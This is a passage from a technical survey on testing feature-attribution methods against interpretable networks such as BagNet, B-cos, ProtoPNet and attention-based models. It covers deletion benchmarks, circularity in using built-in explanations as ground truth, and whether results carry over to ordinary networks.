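Designers of newer interpretable networks have also used FunnyBirds. Wolf and colleagues evaluated SIC on it. *Tell me why* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2025) followed the approach of Opłatek and colleagues to test several existing prototype networks, and found important problems with the correctness and contrastivity of their explanations. The paper reports that its own design, which adds prototypes to a large pretrained vision model, outperforms these networks on a range of interpretability measures, only some of which come from FunnyBirds.

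Post-hoc methods haven't improved much on this benchmark. *ConEx* (2026) introduces an attribution method that scores 0.64 for correctness on a ResNet, compared with 0.54 to 0.59 for its competitors. A score of 0.64 corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.28, and it comes from the paper that introduces the method. *FunnyNodules* (2025) extends the approach to synthetic medical images and covers both standard and prototype-based models. Its experiments demonstrate the data set, and the models were not tuned enough for a ranking to be very informative.

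### Deleting squares from photographs

The cartoon birds in FunnyBirds are much simpler than photographs. The ImageNet benchmark in which BagNet-33's heatmap scored 0.797 applies the same idea to real images, deleting one of 16 squares at a time. Hesse and colleagues report its scores as rank correlations, so the table converts the FunnyBirds correctness scores back to rank correlations for comparison.

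| Explanation | Network | FunnyBirds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet's heatmap | BagNet-33 | 0.52 | 0.797 |
| B-cos map | B-cos ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 0.314 |
| Integrated Gradients, random-noise baseline | ResNet-50 | 0.12 | 0.255 |
| Grad-CAM | ResNet-50 | 0.10 | 0.236 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.196 |
| RISE | ResNet-50 | 0.12 | 0.131 |
| Input×Gradient | ResNet-50 | 0.08 | 0.070 |

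Hesse and colleagues conclude that intrinsically explainable models outperform standard ones by a large margin. The margin is large for BagNet, but the B-cos map is only 0.06 ahead of the best post-hoc method. BagNet probably does better on ImageNet than on FunnyBirds because the squares deleted from ImageNet images are larger than its patches, while a bird's eye or beak can be smaller than a patch and share it with other parts.

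BagNet's lead may also reflect the network more than the explanation. The same post-hoc methods generally score higher on a VGG-16 than on a ResNet-50, and lower on a vision transformer. Their scores fall as a ResNet gets deeper and rise when its normalisation layers and biases are removed. Some networks are easier to explain than others, and a BagNet should be among the easiest because it adds up evidence from separate patches. Grad-CAM would probably do well on a BagNet too, because there it reproduces the network's own heatmap without the negative values.

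A B-cos network seems unusually sensitive to deletion. Hesse and colleagues trained networks on images with deleted squares, then measured their accuracy with the most damaging square missing from each image. The ResNet-50 was right on 54.0% of the images and the B-cos network on 38.3%, although their accuracies on complete images differed by only one point. The extra training had raised accuracy on the damaged images by 12.0 points for the ResNet-50 and 4.1 for the B-cos network. Some of the B-cos map's errors may therefore come from the network's reaction to missing squares, which no map of the complete image could show.

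### An exact heatmap can get the ranking wrong

Suppose one of a BagNet's image patches contains a bird's beak and another contains its wing. Removing either part from the image leaves the bare body in its patch, and that can also count as evidence for or against the species.

| Patch | Evidence with the part | Evidence without the part | Fall when the part disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 2 | −3 | 5 |
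| Wing | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The heatmap ranks the wing above the beak, while the deletion test ranks the beak above the wing. Both rankings are correct because the heatmap's baseline is zero evidence for each patch, while the deletion test's baseline is a bird that lacks the part. A low score in a deletion test therefore shows that a built-in explanation is a poor reference for methods meant to predict the effect of removing something, but it doesn't prove that the explanation misreports the network's computation.

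Deletion tests also favour one definition of importance. Occluding the same 16 squares would get a perfect score on the ImageNet benchmark because it makes the same deletions and measures the same falls in output, but this wouldn't make occlusion the best attribution method for every purpose.

Removing one part at a time can also hide its influence when other parts can take its place, as with the two wheels. One FunnyBirds example from Opłatek and colleagues has four different sets of three parts, each of which would identify the species. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately, which the real model may not do. They defend the simplification by arguing that the exact explanation is the model itself, which is too complicated to understand, and that most attribution maps also score each feature separately.

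Rank correlation can also miss errors in the size of attributions, as the B-cos unit with inputs 3 and 4 shows. Setting x₁ to zero lowers its output by 1.8, and setting x₂ to zero raises it by 1.2. The built-in explanation, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley values all rank x₁ above x₂, so all three would pass a test based on rank correlation. Comparing the sizes of their attributions with these effects would distinguish them. The built-in explanation matches the effect of x₁ exactly but assigns zero to x₂. Integrated Gradients is far too high for x₁, though close for x₂.

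### Are the changes caused by missing information or by strange images?

The most common objection to deletion tests is that they produce images unlike those the network learned from. In *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) give the example of a network that distinguishes cows from camels. If a tester paints the sky a uniform colour, the prediction may change drastically because the image looks strange, even if the sky was irrelevant. The test would then give a lower score to an explanation that correctly ignored the sky.

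A tester could fill the gap with realistic content from a generative model, but that model may have its own biases. Another approach, ROAR, retrains the network on images without the pixels that an attribution method marks as important. The network has then seen such deletions in training, but each attribution method is tested on a different network. The shape of the deleted region can also reveal the class. If a method removes exactly the pixels of a bird, it leaves a bird-shaped hole that the retrained network can learn to recognise.

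The ImageNet benchmark avoids both problems by deleting one square from half of the training images. The square is chosen at random, regardless of the image's content or class, and all the methods explain the same network. In the test, the complete image has the same weight as its 16 incomplete versions combined, which matches the even split in training. The ranking of methods hardly depends on what replaces the square. Replacing it with random noise instead of zeros gives a ranking that correlates at 0.99 with the original, and using a blurred image gives a correlation of 0.96.

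Hesse and colleagues also ran the test on networks without this extra training, which shows how much unfamiliar images matter. Without the training, Grad-CAM ranked first at 0.342, ahead of Integrated Gradients with a random-noise baseline at 0.261. With it, Grad-CAM fell to 0.236, and Integrated Gradients ranked first at 0.255, almost unchanged. The two rankings of all the methods still correlate at 0.89, so unfamiliar images affect close comparisons more than the overall ranking.

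Training with deletions changes the network, so the test no longer evaluates the original, although the change seems modest. After this training, a ResNet-50's probability for the correct class differed from the original's by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between the original ResNet-50 and a VGG-16. FunnyBirds doesn't need to alter a finished network, because its networks learn from incomplete birds from the start, but its results apply to networks that recognise cartoon birds.

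### B-cos maps find the digit but fail a perturbation test

DiET, a method by Bhalla and colleagues, trains the network itself to be insensitive to deletions. It alternates between looking for the smallest set of pixels that preserves the network's output and fine-tuning the network so that erasing the other pixels changes the output as little as possible. The selected pixels serve as the explanation of the fine-tuned network.

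They compared DiET with other methods on Hard MNIST, where a handwritten digit appears somewhere on a coloured background among smaller digits and patches of noise. If the large digit covers n pixels, the test takes an explanation's n highest-scoring pixels and divides the number of pixels in both sets by the number in either. The rows come from three different networks:

| Explanation | Network | Overlap with the digit |
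|---|---|---|
| B-cos map | Separately trained B-cos network | 0.465 |
| DiET | ResNet-18 after DiET's fine-tuning | 0.461 |
| FullGrad, which adds the effects of biases to the gradient | Original ResNet-18 | 0.389 |
| Grad-CAM | Original ResNet-18 | 0.295 |
| SmoothGrad | Original ResNet-18 | 0.252 |
| Gradient | Original ResNet-18 | 0.117 |

The B-cos map and DiET are effectively tied, since the scores vary by 0.07 to 0.08 from image to image. An overlap of 0.465 means about 63% of the selected pixels belong to the digit. This part of the comparison checks the maps against how the images were made, without deleting any pixels. A faithful map would therefore score lower if the network recognised a 7 from its top stroke alone.

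In the second part, Bhalla and colleagues changed the images by replacing the pixels that each explanation ranked lowest with the average colour of the data set, then measured how well the network still classified the images. If those pixels were irrelevant, accuracy should stay high. DiET did significantly better than the B-cos network, and Bhalla and colleagues conclude that B-cos networks are not robust to changes in irrelevant parts of the image.

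The comparison favours DiET, the method the paper promotes, because DiET's fine-tuning had already replaced pixels with uniform colours close to the average, which is almost exactly what the test does. The B-cos network had no such training. Its accuracy could have dropped because its map ranked important pixels too low, or because large areas of uniform colour disrupted its predictions regardless of which pixels they covered.

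Bhalla and colleagues recognised this ambiguity and ran a control on their own networks, erasing only pixels that were irrelevant by construction and measuring how much the predictions changed. On Hard MNIST, the change was 0.027 for the DiET network and 0.107 for the original ResNet-18, so the original network reacted to the erasure even though the erased pixels were irrelevant. They published no such figure for the B-cos network, so its poor result can't be attributed to the B-cos map. A second data set, of chest X-rays, might have helped, but they couldn't train the B-cos network successfully on it.

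## Is the reasoning circular, and can the circle be broken?

Deletion tests can cast doubt on a network's built-in explanation but can't show that it is correct, so a tester who wants to grade LIME or SHAP against that explanation needs another reason to trust it. The usual reason is that the architecture makes the network produce the explanation while computing its output, so the explanation must be right. Critics reply that this assumes what the tester should have established.

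### From self-explaining models to answer keys

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that interpretable models provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model computes. She thinks post-hoc explanations can't be as faithful. If an explanation agreed with a black box everywhere, it could replace the black box. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and its users can't be sure where.

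Reproducing a model's predictions doesn't show that an explanation is correct either. Rudin describes a model that predicts new arrests from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in her data. A second model that used race could reproduce most of the predictions, but it would be a wrong explanation, because the original never used race.

She wants people to use interpretable models for decisions such as bail and parole, and is not trying to grade attribution methods. Amorim and colleagues do use an interpretable model to grade them in *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability*. They reason that ProtoPNet's heatmap can serve as ground truth because the network produces it without an external method, and such explanations are considered more faithful. They support the claim about faithfulness by citing the paper that introduced ProtoPNet, and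 don't test it themselves.

Even a perfectly faithful explanation may not contain the numbers that a tester needs. One of Rudin's examples is a complete model that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
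4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

For a 19-year-old man with five prior offences, the model stops at rule 1, so the explanation is his age and sex. If the baseline is a 40-year-old woman with no prior offences and a predicted arrest counts as 1, the exact Shapley values are 1/6 for age, 1/6 for sex and 2/3 for prior offences. The largest score goes to a feature that the model never checked for this man, because his prior offences alone would have been enough to predict arrest, while his age and sex matter only together. Occlusion gives all three features zero, because changing any one of them still leaves a rule that predicts arrest. The rule list does explain itself, as Rudin says, but using "age and sex" as the ground truth would mark both methods wrong even though each computed its own quantity correctly.

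### A claim that needs verification

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against taking Rudin's argument at face value. They call inherent interpretability "merely a claim that needs to be verified" and ask researchers to test built-in explanations the same way as post-hoc ones. They also exclude human judgement from these tests, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation's faithfulness wouldn't need the explanation.

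Their warning is right about labels, but some architectures provide a proof. An additive model's terms are its formula, so they don't need to be verified by experiment. Rudin, who helped design ProtoPNet, describes its explanations as the model's actual computations. That is true of the similarity scores and their weights, but not of the enlarged heatmap.

The tests also rest on assumptions that need checking. Jacovi and Goldberg group existing tests by their assumptions and leave open whether those assumptions are valid. One assumption is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently is unfaithful. The models 2x₁ and x₁ + x₂ are a counterexample if the two features are always equal, because they make the same predictions from different features. A test based on this assumption would reject a correct reference.

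Jacovi and Goldberg also want to grade faithfulness by degree instead of judging explanations as faithful or not, and the degree could vary with the model, the task and the kind of input. They expect every method to fail somewhere, since an explanation that simplifies a model loses information. For an explanation used as a reference, it would also help to state the level of detail at which it is faithful. BagNet's heatmap, for example, is exact for patches but doesn't define a score for single pixels.

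### Three ways a test can be circular

A tester may assume without proof that the reference is faithful. A proof can remove the need for this assumption, though often only partly. For B-cos networks, the proof shows that the contributions add up to the output, but not that this way of dividing the output among the inputs is better than the many others. For ProtoPNet, no proof shows that the heatmaps locate a match correctly, and experiments suggest that they don't.

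The reference may also share its definition of a contribution with the winning method. A proof doesn't remove this circularity and often reveals it. For example, SHAP's success on additive models is evidence that its software works, but not that its definition is right. Testers can separate these two questions by working out in advance what score an exact implementation of each method would get. If that score is perfect, a good result supports only the software, while a bad one points to an error in the software or in the conversion of units.

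Finally, the tester may choose an architecture that suits one family of methods, even if none of the methods shares the reference's definition. If Ribeiro and colleagues had used only logistic regressions, they would have missed most of the weakness that decision trees exposed in the greedy word-removal method. No theorem about the reference can fix this, because the problem is the choice of test. The remedy is to use several architectures that favour different methods.

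| Architecture | What a proof covers | Method that matches by definition | Methods that the design favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model | Each term, once centred | Interventional Shapley values | Methods that score features separately |
| BagNet | Each patch's evidence | Grad-CAM, for positive evidence | Methods that score whole regions |
| B-cos network | The sum over pixels | Input×Gradient with the cosine factors held constant | Methods that multiply inputs by weights |
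| ProtoPNet | Each prototype's contribution, but not its location | None | Methods with smooth, coarse maps |
| X-DNN | Integrated Gradients from zero | Integrated Gradients | Methods based on gradients |
| HarsanyiNet | Shapley values from zero | Shapley values | Methods that mask groups of features |

### Attention weights looked like an explanation too

Researchers in language processing had a similar dispute about attention weights. Their classifiers used an LSTM to produce a vector for each word. An LSTM is a network that reads a text word by word and keeps a memory of what it has read. An attention layer then gave the vectors weights that summed to 1, and the network classified the weighted average. Many papers presented these weights as a heatmap of the important words.

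The output of such a network, before it is converted to a probability, is a sum over word positions, much like BagNet's sum over patches. Each position contributes its attention weight times the evidence in its vector. The heatmap shows only the weight, so a word with a weight of 0.5 looks important even if its evidence is zero. A position's vector can also depend on every word in the text, as a position in ProtoPNet's grid can depend on distant pixels.

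*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) compared attention weights with the gradient for each word and with the change in output when the word is left out. Agreement was measured by Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On seven binary classification data sets, the average correlation with the gradient was between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the data set and class. With a simpler network that processed each word separately before the attention layer, it was between 0.65 and 0.81. This suggests that much of the disagreement arises because the original network mixes information between words before the attention layer.

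Jain and Wallace stress that neither measure is ground truth. They also hold the attention weights constant when computing the gradient, so it omits a word's effect on those weights. Leaving out words doesn't have this limitation, and its correlations with attention in the LSTM were also low, from 0.05 to 0.44.

They then changed the attention weights while keeping the word vectors the same. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste", and shuffling them changed the output by a median of 0.006. They also searched for different weights and found some that emphasised "was" instead and gave practically the same prediction. They found such substitutes for many texts, but these were harder to find for hospital records that the network classified as showing diabetes, probably because those classifications depend on a few words.

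If three positions all carry evidence of 2, the weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) both give an output of 2. An LSTM can give positions the same evidence by spreading the information from one word across the text.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that these substitute weights don't belong to any trained model. Training fits the attention layer together with the rest of the network, and replacing its output by hand breaks that connection. They also tested whether the networks needed attention by making all the attention weights equal. On two news data sets, this lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) by less than 0.01. One of these, where the task is to tell hockey posts from baseball posts, had produced Jain and Wallace's lowest correlations, so those correlations are weak evidence about networks that do depend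 on attention.

For a fairer test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete networks to copy the original's predictions while using different attention weights. On four data sets, they found networks with clearly different attention weights whose F1 scores were within 0.01 of the original's. They then fed various sets of weights to a simple network that processes each word in isolation, to see which weights helped it most. The table gives its F1 scores.

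| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to use different attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were clearly more useful than the substitutes, except on anaemia. Part of the gap on diabetes may arise because the substitute weights came from a version of the copying network with an F1 score of only 0.690, compared with 0.775 for the original. On the film data, the copies were about as accurate as the originals, so the gap there is better evidence that the original weights were more useful.

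Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that trained attention captures something meaningful about the words, and that it can provide an explanation, though not the only one. They accept that their copying networks should worry anyone who wants one true, faithful interpretation.

This defence may be enough for a reader who wants some insight into a model, but not for a tester who wants a reference. Using one explanation as the reference means counting every other explanation as wrong, so the tester has to show that it is the right one for the chosen quantity. The experiment with the simple network doesn't show this, because it measures whether the weights help a different model, not whether they describe what the LSTM computed.

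Later results suggest that the answer varies between networks. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) reports that substitute weights are harder to find after training that includes predicting masked words. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the copying method did not produce different weights for question answering or for inference between sentences. Some researchers now check their own model's weights. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), which predicts the laws relevant to a legal case, treats attention as a partial explanation and tests it by removing the sentences with the highest weights.

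### Graph networks that select their own explanation

Graph neural networks classify structures such as molecules, where atoms are nodes and bonds are links. In each layer, every atom combines its own information with that of its neighbours. Self-explainable versions also highlight part of the graph as the reason for the prediction. If a network selects this part after its layers have mixed the atoms' information, the selected atoms may carry information from outside the highlighted part.

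In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) tested several of these networks with different measures of faithfulness. They found limitations in both the networks and the measures, so running Jacovi and Goldberg's "same tests" may not settle whether a built-in explanation is faithful.

*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) describes "trivial explanations", which reproduce the prediction but can be counter-intuitive. For example, suppose a network labels a molecule toxic if it contains chlorine. For a molecule without chlorine, a single carbon atom is enough to reproduce the label "not toxic", but the label depends on the whole molecule having no chlorine. This explanation would pass a test that keeps only the highlighted part, because the prediction stays the same. If the carbon atom became the reference, an attribution method that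 spread its scores over the whole molecule would be rated poorly.

### Regions that cannot influence the output

Testers can avoid relying on a built-in explanation by making sure that part of the input has no effect. Rao, Böhle and Schiele do this with a grid of images and a network whose regions are disconnected by construction, so the class score under test receives information from only one cell. Any attribution to the other cells is therefore wrong, and the tester can tell this without knowing how the network uses the connected cell.

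As in the single-patch check on a BagNet, gradient methods pass automatically, but Grad-CAM can fail. Suppose a feature map has a value of 4 in the connected cell and 6 in a disconnected one, and the class score equals the first value. If Grad-CAM uses a layer that spans both cells, it multiplies both values by the average slope of 0.5, giving scores of 2 and 3, so 60% of the heatmap falls on the disconnected cell. Occlusion and exact Shapley values also pass, but LIME can give the disconnected cell a small score by chance because it fits its linear model to a limited number of samples.

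The cells have to be separated throughout the network. If only the last layer is disconnected from the other cells, earlier layers can still carry information across cell borders, so an attribution just outside the connected cell may be correct.

This reference largely avoids the problem of a shared definition, since most definitions give zero to an input that can't affect the output. The activation pattern and observational Shapley values are exceptions, because they can give a non-zero score to an unused feature correlated with a used one. Filling the cells with unrelated images removes that correlation, so a non-zero score would be hard to defend even under these two definitions.

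The resulting reference is incomplete, though, because a method could put all its attribution on an irrelevant corner of the connected cell and still get a perfect score. The test therefore catches only one kind of error, and it can't rank the methods that pass automatically. The network is also less realistic, because the separation prevents it from combining evidence from distant parts of an image, as an ordinary network can.

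### Networks with hand-set weights

A tester can get a more complete reference by also deciding how the network uses its input. In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) set the weights of four LSTMs by hand instead of training them. The networks classify strings from formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules) without error. All five attribution methods that Hao tested on them produced erroneous heatmaps.

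Calling a heatmap wrong still requires a decision about what it should show. Suppose a hand-built network accepts any string with an "a" somewhere before a "b". In the string "acbb", a tester might expect the "a" and the first "b" to matter, or the "a" and both "b"s. Occlusion gives each "b" a score of zero because the other "b" still follows the "a" when one is removed. Knowing every weight in the network doesn't determine which answer is right.

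Hand-set weights can also cause problems that are less common in trained networks. For example, designers may use large weights to make a unit behave like an on/off switch, whose slope is almost zero away from the switching point. A gradient method then gives a near-zero score to a symbol that determined the output. The method has computed the slope correctly, but the slope is a poor measure of importance for this network.

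In controlled-data checks, a trained network may not rely on the features that the designer intended. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) fixes this by designing the data and setting the network's weights by hand, so the researchers know which features the network uses.

Their reference can expose omissions as well as false alarms, which the disconnected grid can't do within the connected cell. But they don't train the network, so it lacks the messy, overlapping representations that make real networks hard to explain. They present the setup as a sanity check, arguing that a method that is unfaithful in a controlled environment can be unreliable elsewhere. The setup also allows controlled experiments, such as changing one part of the network to find out what causes a method's error.

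Knowing which features a network uses doesn't determine how much each one contributes. For example, if a network multiplies two features with values 2 and 3, knowing that it uses both doesn't show how to divide the output of 6 between them. A tester can choose to grade only whether a method finds the right features, which requires few assumptions but ignores the size of the scores. Grading the sizes requires a definition of contribution, and the test will favor methods that use the same definition.

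## Do results on interpretable networks carry over to ordinary ones?

People who test attribution methods on transparent models usually want to use those methods on ordinary networks. They commonly argue that a method that fails on a simple model can't be trusted on a complex one, but that success on the simple model proves little. Carmichael and Scheirer make the first claim because typical networks contain more interactions than their test models, and those interactions involve more features.

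An example illustrates the second claim. Suppose two fragments of a collage add 4 and 2 to a BagNet's score. Occlusion and Shapley values both return 4 and 2, so both match the reference. An ordinary network might add another 6 when both fragments are present, for a total of 12. Occlusion then gives 10 and 8, while Shapley values give 7 and 5. Testing the two methods on the BagNet alone would not reveal this disagreement.

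### Is the simpler model always easier to explain?

The first claim assumes that whatever made the method fail on the simple model is also present in the complex one. This is plausible if the method failed because it ignores interactions. But the failure can also come from something specific to the test, such as the flat gradients of hand-built networks or the uncentred curves that lower the scores of partial dependence plots on additive models. It can also come from a poor baseline. For example, filling a region with zeros gives an ordinary network a patch of plain colour, but it gives a B-cos network six-channel values that no image can contain.

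The results of Carmichael and Scheirer also show that error needn't grow with a model's complexity. LIME, MAPLE and PDP all did better on the additive neural network than on the GAM for each of the three tabular data sets, and LIME's error on the FICO credit data was about a fifth as large on the network. SHAPR did worse on the network for the one tabular data set where it ran. Someone who had tested LIME only on the GAM would have greatly overestimated its error on the network.

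Whether a result carries over therefore depends on how much the two models have in common, which researchers can measure.

### How similar are BagNets to ordinary networks?

Brendel and Bethge compared BagNets with several ordinary convolutional networks. The correlation between a BagNet's logits and those of VGG-16 was 0.70 for BagNet-9, 0.79 for BagNet-17 and 0.88 for BagNet-33. They treat these correlations as only a first hint, because they don't show how either network reached its decision. Any two networks that learn the same labels will have correlated logits, so the 0.88 would be easier to interpret alongside the correlation between VGG-16 and another ordinary network.

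A second comparison tested for interactions between distant parts of an image. The researchers divided each image into a grid of squares and selected every second square in every second row, about a quarter of the image. They replaced each selected square with its own average colour, first one at a time and then all at once. For a BagNet, if the gaps between the squares are wide enough, the sum of the falls in the logit from the individual replacements equals the fall from replacing all the squares at once.

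For VGG-16, the effect of replacing all the squares together correlated closely with the sum of their separate effects when the squares were more than about 30 pixels apart, which suggests few interactions at that distance. The interactions were stronger in deeper and more accurate networks. However, the correlation can be high even when the effects don't add up. It would be a perfect 1 if replacing all the squares together always had half the effect of the separate replacements combined.

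VGG-16 also classifies images well after their layout is destroyed. Brendel and Bethge used a texture-synthesis algorithm that scrambles an image while roughly preserving its local features. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people find the scrambled images much harder to recognise. The algorithm doesn't work with ResNets or DenseNets, so this result is not evidence about them.

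A patch-level result from a BagNet is therefore more likely to hold for VGG-16 than for a deeper network such as ResNet-152. But VGG-16 resembles a BagNet in how it combines distant regions, and the resemblance may not extend to what it computes within each region.

### Another network's heatmap can win a masking test

Brendel and Bethge also asked whether ordinary networks depend on the same parts of an image as BagNets do. They ranked patches of 8 × 8 pixels by their scores in a heatmap, masked the top 100 (about an eighth of the image), and recorded the probability of the class that had originally ranked first. A lower probability means the masked patches mattered more to the network's prediction.

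The gradient, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT maps were computed on the network under test, but the BagNet maps came from the BagNets, which had no access to that network.

| Source of the heatmap | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-169 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-17 | 0.151 | 0.263 | 0.371 | 0.326 |
| BagNet-9 | 0.158 | 0.281 | 0.394 | 0.339 |
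| BagNet-33 | 0.193 | 0.291 | 0.393 | 0.359 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.162 | 0.379 | 0.479 | 0.423 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.250 | 0.492 | 0.580 | 0.515 |
| LRP | 0.326 | 0.545 | 0.614 | 0.571 |
| Gradient | 0.369 | 0.528 | 0.602 | 0.589 |

BagNet-17's map did best on every network. DeepLIFT beat BagNet-33 on VGG-16, but on the three deeper networks all the BagNet maps beat all the post-hoc methods.

These results show that the networks are sensitive to many of the same patches, but not that a BagNet's heatmap correctly attributes VGG-16's output. If someone retrained VGG-16 to rely on a watermark, the BagNet's heatmap for any photograph would not change. The heatmap succeeds because both networks respond to informative parts of the object, and a map that only located the object might also do well.

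Similar logits didn't lead to a better map, either. Of the three BagNets, BagNet-33 has the logits closest to VGG-16's, yet its map did worst on that network. Its larger patches may locate the evidence too coarsely for masks only 8 pixels wide.

### Converting an ordinary network into a B-cos network

Instead of looking for an interpretable network that resembles an ordinary one, a tester can start with the ordinary network and modify it. Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, convert pretrained image networks into B-cos networks in three steps:

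1. Rewrite the first layer so that it accepts six colour channels instead of three.
2. Set B to 2 throughout the network and remove all the biases.
3. Train the network further on its original task to recover its accuracy.

The first step doesn't change the network's output. Image networks usually receive colour values with the average subtracted, so the extra channel for one minus red is the red value with its sign reversed. If the original weight on red is 2 and the input is 0.6, the contribution is 1.2. The converted layer applies weights 1 and −1 to inputs 0.6 and −0.6, which also gives 1.2. The method keeps the ReLU units, which the original B-cos networks don't need, and doesn't scale the weights to length 1.

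The other two steps change the function the network computes. ResNet-18's ImageNet accuracy rose from 69.6% to 71.5%, and its localisation score on the grid pointing game rose from 21.4% to 87.6%. When the researchers kept the biases, the localisation score reached only 47.2%. Five of the twelve converted networks were more accurate than their originals, but the accuracy of a ResNet-50 with stronger pretrained weights fell from 80.9% to 77.3%.

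Both of ResNet-18's localisation scores come from the same kind of map, which multiplies each pixel by its weight in the network's linear summary, so the increase must come from the change in the network. Conversion narrows the gap between interpretable and ordinary networks, since the two versions share an architecture and a starting point. But converting a hospital's current network won't explain why that network flagged a scan, because the new explanation describes the converted network.

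Arya and colleagues also converted CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. They trained the converted version to reproduce the original's internal description of each image, which keeps it closer to the original than training on labels would. But two networks can produce similar outputs from different features.

Conversion is useful to a tester mainly because it supplies a matched pair of networks. If the same attribution methods rank in the same order on both, that gives some reason to expect results on the B-cos version to carry over to the original. Arya and colleagues instead compared the built-in maps of converted networks with post-hoc maps of the originals, so their comparison changes both the network and the explanation method.

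### The same methods on both versions of a language model

Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) do include the matched comparison in *B-cos LM*, a study of language models. They used BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, pretrained models that turn text into vectors for a small classifier. They trained an ordinary version and a B-cos version of each model for three tasks: sorting news by topic (AG News), judging film reviews (IMDB) and detecting hate speech (HateXplain). The two versions start from the same pretrained weights but learn the task separately.

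One of their tests adapts the grid pointing game to text. They joined passages from different classes and measured what share of each class's positive attribution fell on that class's passage. Attention weights score exactly 50% because they are the same for every class. The table gives the scores for LIME and Shapley values estimated by sampling, rounded to whole percentages.

| Model and task | LIME, ordinary | Shapley, ordinary | LIME, B-cos | Shapley, B-cos |
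|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, news | 80 | 83 | 79 | 53 |
| BERT, film reviews | 60 | 71 | 60 | 52 |
| BERT, hate speech | 58 | 67 | 59 | 65 |
| DistilBERT, news | 78 | 83 | 78 | 63 |
| DistilBERT, film reviews | 61 | 70 | 61 | 57 |
| DistilBERT, hate speech | 56 | 64 | 59 | 56 |
| RoBERTa, news | 67 | 78 | 63 | 73 |
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 51 | 66 | 53 | 63 |
| RoBERTa, hate speech | 59 | 67 | 64 | 71 |

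Shapley sampling beats LIME in all nine comparisons on the ordinary models but loses five of the nine on the B-cos models. Someone who tested only the B-cos version of BERT on news would find Shapley sampling close to chance and reject it, although it beat LIME on the ordinary version. A variant of Integrated Gradients dropped even more on the same task, from 65% on the ordinary model to 20% on the B-cos model. These cases are direct evidence against the claim that a method which fails on an interpretable model will fail on an ordinary one.

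The cause of the reversal is unclear. RoBERTa doesn't show it, so the B-cos design alone can't be enough to cause it. Shapley sampling and LIME both replace words with the placeholder the models use for hidden text, and a B-cos model may respond to it differently. The Shapley estimates also used only 25 samples, which may be too few for some of the models.

Other results did carry over. On hate speech, the B-cos linear summary scored 70% on the ordinary BERT and Input×Gradient scored 47%. On the B-cos version they scored 78% and 54%, so the ranking was the same and the gap was about the same size.

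Wang and colleagues also found signs that conversion changes what a model relies on. Annotators had labelled 49.0% of the test texts containing the word "black" as hate speech. The ordinary BERT gave that label to 52.9% of them, and the B-cos version to 56.9%. The percentages fit a sample of 102 texts, in which case the two models differ by only four texts. Raising B from 1.5 to 2.5 increased the B-cos version's share to 73.5%, which is much harder to attribute to chance. The study covers only text classifiers, so it provides no evidence about models that generate text.

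### The final layer can change the scores on its own

Changing only a network's classification layer can change how well attribution methods score. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) kept the pretrained part of each image network fixed and trained a new classification layer on top. They trained one version with cross-entropy, the usual loss, which compares the classes with each other, and another with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question.

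On ordinary ResNet-50 networks with four kinds of pretraining, switching to binary cross-entropy raised LRP's score on the grid pointing game by 18 to 40 percentage points. The choice of loss mattered more than the choice of pretraining. The largest rise, from 52% to 92%, was on a network pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from unlabelled images.

The researchers suggest that the reason lies in how cross-entropy turns logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so training has no reason to prefer one set of logits over another. For example, suppose the final layer receives two features, with values of 3 and 2, and has to choose between "cat" and "dog":

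| | Weights for "cat" | Weights for "dog" | Logits | Contributions to "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 3 and 2 | 3 and 0 |
| Second layer | (1, 2) | (0, 3) | 7 and 6 | 3 and 4 |

The difference between the logits is 1 in both cases, so the predicted probabilities are identical. But the first feature contributes most to "cat" in the first layer, and the second feature contributes most in the second layer. Gairola and colleagues built two such layers for a real network. The layers always gave the same predictions, but LRP scored 65.7% with one and 11.9% with the other.

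LRP isn't necessarily wrong in either case, because the two "cat" logits are different sums. A tester can avoid the ambiguity by explaining the difference between the logits, which gives contributions of 3 and −2 for both layers. Training with binary cross-entropy also avoids it, because this loss penalises a high logit for a wrong class.

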